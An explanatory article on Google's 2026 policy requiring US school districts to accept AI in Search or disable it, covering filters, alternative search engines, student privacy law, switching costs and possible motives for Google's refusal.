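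It should also ask how long the company took to repair the filter after Google's last redesign. A filter that fails twice a year but is fixed within an hour would suit most schools. If the repair took a week, an administrator would have to either show students the AI or block Google until then. Few schools would know in advance how quickly the company would make repairs, so the contract should set a deadline.

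### Will filters work after Google's new controls arrive?

Districts' filters for removing AI from Google Search should still work, provided that the district turns Search on. The new controls determine whether a student account can open Search, and a filter then acts on the request or the page. In early 2027, Los Angeles will have to enable Search, including its AI, and keep its own AI block in place. If it leaves Search at the default setting, there will be no results page to filter.

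Guided Learning is the feature most likely to cause early problems. An extension that detects AI Overviews won't necessarily detect a box of questions for a student about mitochondria, so a district could remove the AI summary but leave the AI tutor. The links-only page may avoid this if Google keeps Guided Learning off it, but Google hasn't said whether it will. Filter companies can't test their products properly until more schools have the new version of Search.

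An extension can fairly easily hide a box at the top of a page, but if Google mixed AI-written text into the results themselves, the extension would have to identify which sentences to delete, which is harder. Most of these extensions also run in Google's own browser. There is no sign that Google plans to use its control of the browser against schools, but a district that relies on such an extension depends on Google continuing to allow it.

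Google doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it objects to the filters or will try to avoid breaking them. LAUSD says it has an open dialogue with the company. The Associated Press quotes a company statement that it is building Guided Learning "in partnership with educators", but that doesn't settle either point. Google could remove most of the uncertainty by promising to keep the links-only address working on student accounts, which would take much less work than building a new version of Search.

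Without such a promise, districts are treating filters as a temporary fix. The Associated Press reports that some are considering dropping Google products unless the company gives them a permanent way to avoid the AI. Chicago has begun talking to other search providers while it tests its filter, though Wagner didn't name them.

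## Could schools switch to Bing, DuckDuckGo or another search engine?

A school can replace Google Search on its Chromebooks in about a day. DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google on privacy, offers a version without AI. By early December 2026, New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago had all said they might look for alternatives, but none had announced a switch. Leaving Chromebooks or Google Classroom would take far longer and cost far more.

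### Which districts are considering a switch?

Officials have made only conditional threats to look for another search engine, a more cautious position than the headlines suggest. New York City's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said, "If Google doesn't reconsider their position, we will explore other search options," according to Cedar News' *US school districts weigh breaking ties with Google* (2026). TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026) reports that Chicago's district would "look to other search solutions" if it couldn't offer Google Search without the AI.

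Jack Kelanic, chief information officer for the Los Angeles school district, told a school board committee, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," the Associated Press reports. He did not announce a switch, and the district has less reason to hurry now that it has removed AI Overviews from student devices.

| District | What it has done | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
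| New York City | Said it would explore other search engines if Google didn't change its position | A statement |
| Los Angeles | Told its board that it could switch overnight; is evaluating whether Google Search helps students learn | A remark and a review |
| Chicago | Began talking to other search providers while testing a filter for Google | Early talks |
| Three Village, Long Island | Sent Google's new terms to its technology committee | A review |
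| Oyster Bay-East Norwich, Long Island | Is waiting for details from Google and direction from the state | Nothing yet |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Chose MacBooks to replace its students' Windows PCs and Chromebooks | A decision, but about laptops and made before the dispute |

The Hebrew-language article *The Revolt Against Google Is Spreading* (Adelson, 2026) mentions Bing and DuckDuckGo among the possible replacements, but none of the three big districts has publicly chosen one. No large district appears to have reported testing another search engine in classrooms.

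*Google says schools must use AI or lose search* (Mongelli, 2026) covers the two Long Island districts. Three Village already uses a separate tool to remove the AI from Google Search. Its technology director, Deidre Rubenstrunk, worries that the district will lose that ability and that its youngest students will encounter AI before anyone has taught them about it. Francesco Ianni, the superintendent in Oyster Bay-East Norwich, thought it was too early to speculate, which is reasonable because Google could still change the policy.

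DuckDuckGo told Mongelli that it had received "an influx of administrators" asking about switching, but it gave no number and has an interest in making the demand sound large. KFYI's *DuckDuckGo Targets Schools Amid Google's AI Policy Shift* (2026) mentions a reported 30% rise in installations of DuckDuckGo's app, but that figure covers the general public. Installations had also jumped in May, months before the school dispute, and TechRepublic's *DuckDuckGo Makes AI-Free Search Easier To Set as Default* described the May figures as a sign of more interest, not a mass migration from Google.

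### How do the alternatives compare?

Schools could choose another general search engine, one made for children, or a library database, which searches articles that a publisher has selected. The table's entries on Bing's and Brave's advertising, and those in its last two rows, describe how these products usually work, so a district should confirm them with the supplier.

| Option | AI features | Can an administrator turn the AI off for all students? | Explicit-content filter | Advertising | Data collection | Source of results |
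|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | AI answers and the Copilot chatbot | Partly; ask Microsoft about answers on the results page | Administrators can lock it to strict on the school network | Yes | Searches, IP addresses and cookies | Microsoft's own index |
| DuckDuckGo | Short AI answers and the Duck.ai chatbot | Yes, by sending searches to the no-AI version and blocking the ordinary one | Strict version available, but at a different address from the no-AI version | Yes | The company says it doesn't track searches | Mostly Bing |
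| Brave | "Answer with AI" | Ask Brave; individual users have a setting | Administrators can enforce it on the network | Yes | The company says it doesn't link searches to users | Brave's own index |
| Children's search engines | Varies | Varies | Usually always on | Often | Varies | Often Google or another large engine |
| Library databases | Some publishers have added AI summaries | Usually a matter for the school's contract | Editors choose the content | Usually none | Depends on the contract | The publisher's collection |

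DuckDuckGo comes closest to what the districts have asked Google for. It runs a version of its search engine, at an address beginning with "noai", where every AI feature is off. DuckDuckGo promises to keep that version even if it adds more AI products, a promise Google has not made about its own links-only page. DuckDuckGo's ordinary search page has a feature similar to AI Overviews, called Search Assist, which writes a short answer and links to one or two sources. According to DuckDuckGo, students can then ask follow-up questions in Duck.ai.

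DuckDuckGo has a separate address, beginning with "safe", that always applies its strict filter for explicit content. Tom's Guide's *Ditching Google AI?* points out that a student can't use both this address and the no-AI one for the same search. An administrator who relies on the address alone must therefore choose between enforcing the filter and guaranteeing no AI, a limitation that matters more in a school than at home.

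An administrator could partly work around this by sending students to the no-AI address with the code "kp=1" attached, which applies the strict filter, according to DuckDuckGo's *How To Use the Safe Search Setting To Adjust Adult Content*. That should keep out both AI and adult content, but a student can remove the filter by typing "!safeoff" after a search. The school would still need its own web filter to block explicit sites. Most American schools already have one because federal internet subsidies require it.

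Bing's filter is easier to lock. On its default setting, Bing removes explicit images and videos but leaves explicit text. Microsoft's *Blocking explicit content with SafeSearch* explains how schools can redirect Bing's address on their network to a strict version, where students can't change the filter. Microsoft has offered a similar redirection to remove the Copilot chatbot. Since a network can send Bing's address to only one place, a district that wants both should ask Microsoft how to combine them. It should also ask whether removing the chatbot would remove the AI answers on the results page.

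Brave uses the same kind of network setting to enforce its filter. These settings apply only on the school's network, so a Chromebook may lose them when a student takes it home, unless the school also filters its traffic there.

Brave is the most independent of the smaller search engines because it runs its own index. DuckDuckGo has its own web crawler and takes some information from sources such as Wikipedia, but it gets most of its ordinary links and images from Bing. A district that switched to DuckDuckGo to avoid relying on Google would therefore rely indirectly on Microsoft.

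For younger children, the librarian-checked databases that Common Sense Media recommends may be better than any of these. A third grader who looks up volcanoes in a children's encyclopedia gets a few articles at a suitable reading level, while a general search engine may offer a tourist site and a geology paper. But the databases cover less, and might have nothing about last week's eruption or the history of the student's own town.

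Kiddle, one of the best-known children's search engines, has relied on a search tool that Google lets other websites embed. Before adopting a children's search engine, a district should check whether it will still work after Google's changes and what advertising it carries.

### Rival search engines have AI too

Switching to another search engine doesn't by itself remove AI from search. KFYI notes that DuckDuckGo isn't entirely AI-free, and TechRepublic reports that DuckDuckGo wants AI to be configurable. Ross advises districts to check each alternative's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with their existing systems.

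This is a strong objection to choosing Bing simply because it isn't Google. A district could spend a month moving to Bing and end up with a similar summary above the links. The objection is weaker against DuckDuckGo's no-AI version, since schools mainly want a reliable way to turn AI off and don't need the whole company to avoid it.

Even that version can't exclude all AI-generated content. DuckDuckGo tries to filter out AI-generated images, but a link may still lead to an article written by a chatbot. A district that has promised parents an AI-free search page could keep that promise, but it would be unwise to guarantee that students won't encounter AI-generated material in their research.

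### What do the student privacy laws require?

Two federal laws matter most when a district chooses a search engine, and they apply to different parties.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education. It generally forbids them to disclose personal information from students' education records without written consent. An exception allows a school to share records with a company that does a job the school's own staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records, and the company can't use them for its own purposes.

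The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies whose websites or apps are aimed at children under 13, and to companies that know they are collecting personal information from a child that young. They normally need a parent's consent first. Personal information includes a cookie or IP address that could identify the same child over time, although a company may use one without consent for limited purposes such as keeping its site running. The Federal Trade Commission has allowed schools to consent in place of parents if the company uses the information only for education.

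If a search engine needs no account and receives only a student's query and the school's IP address, the school has probably disclosed nothing from the student's education records, so FERPA has little effect. If the district instead sends the company a class list to create student accounts, FERPA applies and the district needs a suitable agreement. COPPA could matter in either case, because a company that signs up an elementary school knows it is serving children under 13. The district should find out whether the company stores searches, for how long, and whether it uses them for advertising.

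DuckDuckGo has an advantage because it doesn't need students to sign in. The company says it never tracks searches and that it makes money from search ads without exploiting users' data. A forum post, *How does DuckDuckGo source its search results from Bing?*, quotes the company's explanation that it passes requests to partners through its own servers, so the partners don't receive the user's IP address. These are the company's own statements, so a district should get the important ones in writing.

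Switching might not worsen the district's legal position, since Google Search is already outside Workspace for Education and needs parental consent. But state laws can be stricter than federal ones. New York, for example, requires detailed privacy terms when a company receives student data from a school.

### How would a school change the search engine on its Chromebooks?

Students could install DuckDuckGo's No-AI Search extension themselves, if the school allowed it. It had about 9,000 users when the Chrome Web Store listed that figure, which is fewer people than many single districts have students. A district would do better to set the search engine centrally, so that students can't change it back:

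1. In Google's admin console, the administrator puts a few test accounts in their own unit.
2. The administrator opens the Chrome settings for users and browsers. Securly, which sells web filters to schools, gives the path as Devices, then Chrome, then Settings.
3. The administrator locks the address bar to the new search engine and enters its search address, with a marker where Chrome should insert the student's words. For DuckDuckGo, this would be the no-AI address with "kp=1" added.
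4. The administrator blocks DuckDuckGo's ordinary address and Duck.ai. The block needs an exception for the no-AI address, which belongs to the same website.
5. The administrator turns off Incognito mode, which Securly warns can let students get around filters, and stops people from using the Chromebook as guests. Otherwise a guest could search with Google, because the new search setting belongs to the student's account.
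6. Teachers and students test the result. If it works, the administrator applies it to more grades.

The guest setting is separate because it belongs to the laptop. According to Google's *Set ChromeOS device policies*, such settings apply to anyone who uses the device, even someone signed in with a personal Gmail account.

Kelanic's "literally overnight" is about right for how long the setting itself takes to change. Google warns that users may intermittently get the old setting for up to a day after a change to its existing Search switch, so Friday afternoon would be a sensible time to change search engines.

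Before early 2027, even a district that hasn't decided what to do should prepare to switch search engines. A Chromebook's address bar normally sends searches to Google. If Google turns Search off and the district hasn't chosen a replacement, a student who types "mitochondria" there will presumably get a message that Search isn't available. Students could still visit another search engine's website, but some younger ones might think the internet had stopped working.

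A school that switched would still depend on Google for almost everything else involved in searching. Students would sign in with Google accounts to laptops that run Google's operating system, and search from Google's browser. Administrators would use Google's console to keep students off Google Search.

### What would switching cost?

Changing the setting costs little, and none of the three general search engines charges for ordinary searches. Switching would mostly take staff time. No district has published an estimate, but suppose a district has 300 teachers, its technology staff spend 20 hours on setup and testing, and every teacher attends a half-hour introduction. The training would take 150 hours of staff time, more than seven times as much as the technical work. A short video and a page of instructions would greatly reduce the training time.

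Teachers would also have to find and change worksheets that tell students to "Google it" or link to a Google results page. High school students who rely on saved libraries in Google Scholar could lose more.

Students' habits are a smaller problem than they seem. Many students would type Google's address for the first few weeks, see a message that it was unavailable, and then learn to search from the address bar.

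The quality of results is harder to predict, because no published study appears to compare how well these search engines serve students. DuckDuckGo's links come mostly from Bing, so testing it gives a fair idea of Bing's results without the AI. Judging by its title, Windows Central's *Is Bing search minus AI better than Google?* compares those results with Google's. Both alternatives may fall short of Google on some local, recent or non-English questions.

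A district could run a small test before deciding. Its librarians could take 50 questions from real assignments, enter them into each search engine, and count how often the first five links include a reliable page that students of that age can read. If Google found such a page for 46 questions and DuckDuckGo for 43, most schools could accept the difference. If the gap was much larger for searches in Spanish, a district with many English learners might decide to filter Google's AI instead of switching.

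A district might not need to use the same search tool in every grade. A Google spokesperson told Mongelli that administrators would still be able to turn AI features on or off for different grades or groups. If that includes the new Search control, a district could give library databases to elementary students, DuckDuckGo to middle schools, and Google Search to high schools that wanted it.

### Why are Classroom and Chromebooks harder to leave?

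Google Search doesn't store a school's work, so a school can try another search engine and switch back the next day. Google Classroom would be harder to replace because it holds assignments, students' submissions and teachers' comments, often with links to files in Google Drive. If a history teacher has 120 assignments that each open a Google Doc, a new search engine affects none of them. But if the district moved to another company's software, someone would have to transfer the assignments, check that the documents still looked right, and replace the links for that teacher and hundreds of others.

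Students also often use their Google accounts to sign in to reading programs, math websites and other products, and the district would have to reconnect each one. It would need to retrain teachers in software they use all day, and would probably wait until summer to avoid losing work in the middle of a term.

Replacing laptops would add a large cost. *A school district's switch to MacBook Neos signals a big problem* (2026) reports that 93% of US school districts used at least some Chromebooks in 2025. Kansas City is replacing 30,000 Windows PCs and Chromebooks. Even 30,000 new Chromebooks, at the typical price of $300 to $400 each, would cost $9 million to $12 million. A district that had bought its laptops recently would also lose years of use from them.

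Kansas City's switch to Apple shows that a large district can leave, but the district made that choice in May, six months before the Search announcement. Also in May, Google introduced "Googlebooks", laptops built around AI and designed to replace Chromebooks. A district that wants less AI may therefore have to reconsider its laptops when it next replaces them, even if it settles the search question now.

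The Associated Press reports that districts are considering dropping Google products entirely unless they get a permanent way around the AI. Most are more likely to do this in their next round of purchases than in early 2027. Switching search engines first would be much easier, and a district would learn how well its staff and students cope with the change before putting their assignments at risk.

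## Why did Google refuse to offer schools Search without AI?

Google has said little about its refusal beyond claiming that Search and AI are "deeply integrated", so critics have suggested other motives. None of them has produced an internal document about the decision. The explanation that fits best is that Google had already decided to give everyone AI in Search and made no exception for schools. But that doesn't explain why Google will also turn Search off by default.

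### Google's own account

LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) reports that Chris Phillips said in a virtual briefing on Monday 2 November, the day before the announcement, that schools could choose not to have Search at all. Google had therefore considered the schools that wanted links without AI before the backlash began, and refused them deliberately.

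Google says it created the new controls because schools asked for them. It wrote on X that it was responding to feedback from educators "in recent months", and Schwartz quotes its aim of giving school leaders "control and confidence". That could explain why Google lets schools turn Gemini off, but a links-only Search would give them even more control. Farrell (2026) points out in *Google offers tepid response to accusations it would hold Search hostage* that Google's reply to the first day's criticism seemed to ignore the main complaint. When NPR asked for comment ten days later, Google referred Carrillo to the original announcement.

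Search will be off by default, and the simplest explanation is consistency. Google promised schools control over AI, so it could hardly leave on a product that it now calls "AI Search", a slogan TechRadar reported. Integration can't explain the default, because Google could have put the three Gemini products behind switches and left Search on, as before. No district appears to have asked for this default.

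Google hasn't said this. Withholding Search from schools that turn off its AI also lost the company some goodwill. Jodi Carreon, who runs the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, was excited when she first read that schools could turn the AI off, according to Carrillo. Google might have pleased some of its strongest critics if it had let those schools keep Search.

### The cost of a second search engine

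Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology and former president of Goucher College, told Rogelberg that Google and other companies seem to be "streamlining and integrating AI", which he assumed was reducing their costs. One search engine is cheaper to maintain than two, and the difference may be growing. Google announced a redesign of the search box in May 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* describes a box that uses AI to suggest queries and accepts images as well as words. A school version might now need an older search box as well as an older results page.

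Cost would also explain why Google refuses parents the same setting, since a company that found exceptions expensive would turn everyone down.

But Guided Learning is itself a special version of Search for student accounts, and it probably costs more to build and run than a page of links. Google also has a system for leaving out AI Overviews, which Robby Stein, its vice president of product for Search, described in a CNN interview covered by Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*. Google tries the summaries on a type of question and removes them from similar questions if people don't engage with them. Connecting such a system to a school's settings would take work, but Google doesn't appear to have said publicly that the cost would be too high.

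### Forming habits in future customers

Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, guessed that Google was "doubling down" to "try and force people to use AI" for business reasons. Rogelberg reports his comment alongside an internal Google presentation from November 2020, which became an exhibit in a federal court case in California. The presentation described the value of reaching students while they are young: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." When the documents became public, a Google spokesperson said they "mischaracterized our work". The spokesperson may have meant that the published extracts were unrepresentative.

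The presentation is good evidence that some people at Google saw schools as a source of future customers, as most companies that sell to schools probably do. It is much weaker evidence about the AI policy, because it predates ChatGPT by two years and is about loyalty to Google generally. Wanting that loyalty is a reason to keep students on Google Search even without the AI, since a student who spends four years of high school using DuckDuckGo may never come back.

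Refusing makes sense as a way to get students used to Google's AI only if most reluctant districts then accept Search with AI. Suppose 100 districts of equal size want Search without AI, and Google values a student who gets used to its AI 10% more than one who uses only the links. Offering Search without AI would keep all 100 districts, worth 1 unit each. Refusing would be worth 1.1 units for each district that accepted the AI, so at least 91 would have to accept it (91 × 1.1 = 100.1). If Google valued students used to its AI 50% more than the others, 67 districts would be enough.

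Google may expect nearly all the schools to stay because they depend on so many of its other products. If so, refusing would be a reasonable risk, but nobody outside the company knows whether it thinks this way.

### Advertising and student data

Lila Byock, the founder of Schools Beyond Screens, told LA School Report that "educational value — not shareholder value" should determine what classrooms use. Neither advertising, Google's main source of money from searches, nor the data that helps it improve its products explains the refusal well.

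If Google wanted advertising money from children, it would offer schools Search without AI. Students see no Google search ads when their school leaves Search off. Google's promise to keep ads out of Core Services doesn't cover Search, but its privacy notice for school accounts separately promises not to use K-12 students' personal information to target ads. Any untargeted ads could appear just as well on a links-only page.

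Google's promises about AI training have a similar gap. *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* says Google uses no Workspace for Education data to train AI models. Google's *Advancing education* makes a narrower promise that the company won't use Core Services data "without permission" to train the models behind Gemini and Search. Since Search is outside Workspace for Education, neither promise clearly covers what a student types into it.

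Google also wants to use more of students' data to personalise Search. In August, Common Sense Media warned that Google was introducing personalised recommendations based on saved activity and location, and that they would be on by default even for school accounts of students under 18. Google says administrators can control the recommendations for these students.

Google may therefore have refused because it wanted data from students. But it could still record searches and clicks on a links-only page, and most of the data it would lose is what students type in conversations with AI Mode. It would lose much more if a school left Search off.

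### Competition with ChatGPT

The May TechRadar article argued that Google "has no choice" but to put AI throughout Search, because some people now turn to ChatGPT instead. By one measure, ChatGPT had less than 25% of the search market and Google about 80%, but ChatGPT was growing.

PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on why search won't die when AI answers everything* attributes the change to a long-running technical plan rather than panic. Reid, who runs Search, said AI Overviews became practical once the models were fast and good enough. In January 2026, Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide. Before the school dispute, Reid had also rejected the idea of a choice between AI and search. "We don't see it as that split," she told Semafor, in an interview covered by Search Engine Land.

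Both accounts could be right, since a company can follow a long-term plan and still speed it up because of a competitor. Either way, Google was putting AI into Search for everyone, so it had no AI-free product ready when schools wanted one.

Competition with ChatGPT is a poor reason to withhold Search without AI from a district with a moratorium. Los Angeles blocks AI chatbots on its Chromebooks, so students there can't switch to ChatGPT during a lesson. In schools like these, Google competes with other search engines instead.

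### The publishers' lawsuits

Carrillo's NPR report of 13 November describes only one theory about Google's motives in detail, though its headline mentions "some theories". Tracy Pizzo, the former Google employee, suspects that the company is protecting its court victories over publishers, because an off switch for schools would suggest that Search and AI Overviews are separate products. The antitrust experts NPR consulted weren't fully convinced but didn't rule it out.

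Pizzo's theory would explain why Google might resist even a cheap and popular exception, since its lawyers would worry more about what an off switch might prove than about its cost. Google didn't answer NPR's questions about a connection, but companies rarely discuss legal strategy with reporters, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

The dates fit Pizzo's theory less well. Google was already defending its refusal to let people turn off AI Overviews in 2025, before it won these rulings, so the victories could at most have strengthened an existing policy. Pizzo also left Google in 2022 and doesn't claim inside knowledge of the decision. Her theory is a reasonable guess about how a company's lawyers might think, but nothing public shows that Google's lawyers influenced this policy.

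### Pressure on districts that restricted AI

Lina Khan accused Google of trying to "coerce schools into adopting AI", and Bernie Sanders called the policy "extortion", Farrell reports.

Los Angeles school board member Kelly Gonez told the board's AI committee on 13 November that "the timing is not coincidental," according to Merod. She said the two largest districts had taken a strong stand against AI, and then one of the largest technology companies had told them they had to have it.

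Google announced the policy 62 days after New York City and Los Angeles restricted AI. But it probably didn't decide every part of the policy at the same time:

| Part of the policy | What is known about its history | Did it exist before the September moratoriums? |
|---|---|---|
| No Search without AI | Google defended this in 2025, and it was still true in July 2026 | Yes |
| Guided Learning in Search | Google launched the method in Gemini in August 2025 and planned the Search pilot for November 2026 | Work had probably begun |
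| Gemini off by default | This was Google's rule for teenagers in 2025, but it turned on the Gemini tab in Classroom in August 2026 | The idea did; the new version probably didn't |
| Search off by default | Google announced it on 3 November 2026 | Unknown |

Google already had no AI-free Search before the moratoriums, so the policy wasn't a response to them. Common Sense Media (2026) had pointed out the lack of one in July, and Google was already applying the same rule to adults by June, according to its *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

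Gonez's argument is stronger for the new defaults. In August Google was turning on the Gemini tab for students of all ages, so it seems unlikely that the company was already planning to turn the same product off. Google also announced the controls before it could give schools full details, which suggests that it decided late.

But the August backlash could explain that timing just as well as the moratoriums. Administrators had complained that Google gave them too little notice, and turning Gemini off by default was an obvious response. Google may have planned to include Search from the beginning, or added it after seeing what New York and Los Angeles had done. The public dates don't show which, though internal emails from August to October probably would.

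Other details make it less likely that Google was applying pressure deliberately. Google lets schools turn on Search without Gemini, although requiring both would have put far more pressure on New York. It also hasn't publicly objected to Los Angeles removing the summaries. And if Google simply wanted more children to use AI, it could have left everything on.

Byock told LA School Report that Google was "refusing to take no for an answer". That fairly describes the choice facing a district that wants Search without AI, but it doesn't show that Google designed the policy to punish districts that had said no.

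### Moving responsibility to schools

Another possibility is that Google wants schools to take responsibility for the AI their students use. No prominent critic seems to have made this argument in detail, but it explains the new default for Search better than most other explanations do. Google has been showing AI Overviews to students without asking schools. Once an administrator has to turn Search on, Google can tell an angry parent, or a court, that the school chose to do so.

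McNeal reports that the notice telling students Search is unavailable will come from their school, which has a similar effect. A parent whose child can't finish a history project will probably call the principal rather than Google.

By the autumn, Google had reason to worry about being held responsible for harm from its AI. In July, Common Sense Media had given Google's AI search features the lowest safety rating. The lawsuit over a 13-year-old girl's use of AI on a school Chromebook came the day after Google announced the policy, so it could have prompted the policy only if Google knew about it beforehand.

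However, an AI-free version would have reduced Google's legal risk further. A family would have little reason to sue over AI Mode if the school had been able to remove it. An administrator's approval might not protect Google much, because a court that found the product defective could still hold the company responsible. Google may be asking schools to opt in because it wants to share responsibility, but that is no reason to deny them a safer option.

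### Why the motive matters less than the effect

In early 2027, a small district in Kansas will have to accept the AI, find another search engine or maintain a filter, whether Google meant to pressure the district or never thought about it. Critics can object to that without proving bad intentions.

Google's motive could still affect how schools negotiate. If cost is the main obstacle, districts could jointly offer to accept the existing Web filter, locked on, without maps or fact boxes. If Google is counting on students' habits, a public trial of DuckDuckGo would probably worry it more than another letter. If its lawyers object, Google might find it easier to present the option as a safety setting, like SafeSearch, than as a separate product.

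Even without knowing Google's motive, districts could start by asking for the locked Web filter. It would require little from Google, and if Google refused, districts would learn more from its reasons than they have from its public statements.

### Could the policy backfire?

The experts Rogelberg interviewed suggested that AI in Search could reduce Google's use in classrooms. Bowen argues that learning requires hard work, which AI lets students avoid. Many teachers are therefore told to use AI sparingly, perhaps to plan lessons, and not to have students look things up with it. If Google Search comes only with AI, those teachers have a reason to avoid a product they used to recommend. Horvath could see why Google might want more people using AI, but asked about the policy, "from a pure learning angle, why?"

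Hank Thiele, who runs an Illinois high school district, is a more worrying critic for Google because he has been a partner for years and wants his district to keep up with AI. He told Carrillo that the policy may have done "a lot of damage" to schools' trust in Google. He thinks the company handled the message badly and should have said "Our bad," but he expects it to listen to feedback.

Schools may trust Google less and still use its products. None of the big districts that have talked about other search engines has announced a switch, and many small ones will probably turn Search on because that is easiest. If most districts do that, the policy will have done Google little harm beyond a month of bad publicity.

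Within two weeks of the announcement, the policy had led Los Angeles to remove AI Overviews from students' screens, which Google presumably didn't want. Google still supplies the search results there, but students no longer get used to its AI at school. In the earlier example, Los Angeles would now be worth 1 unit to Google instead of 1.1, the same as if Google had offered the AI-free version.
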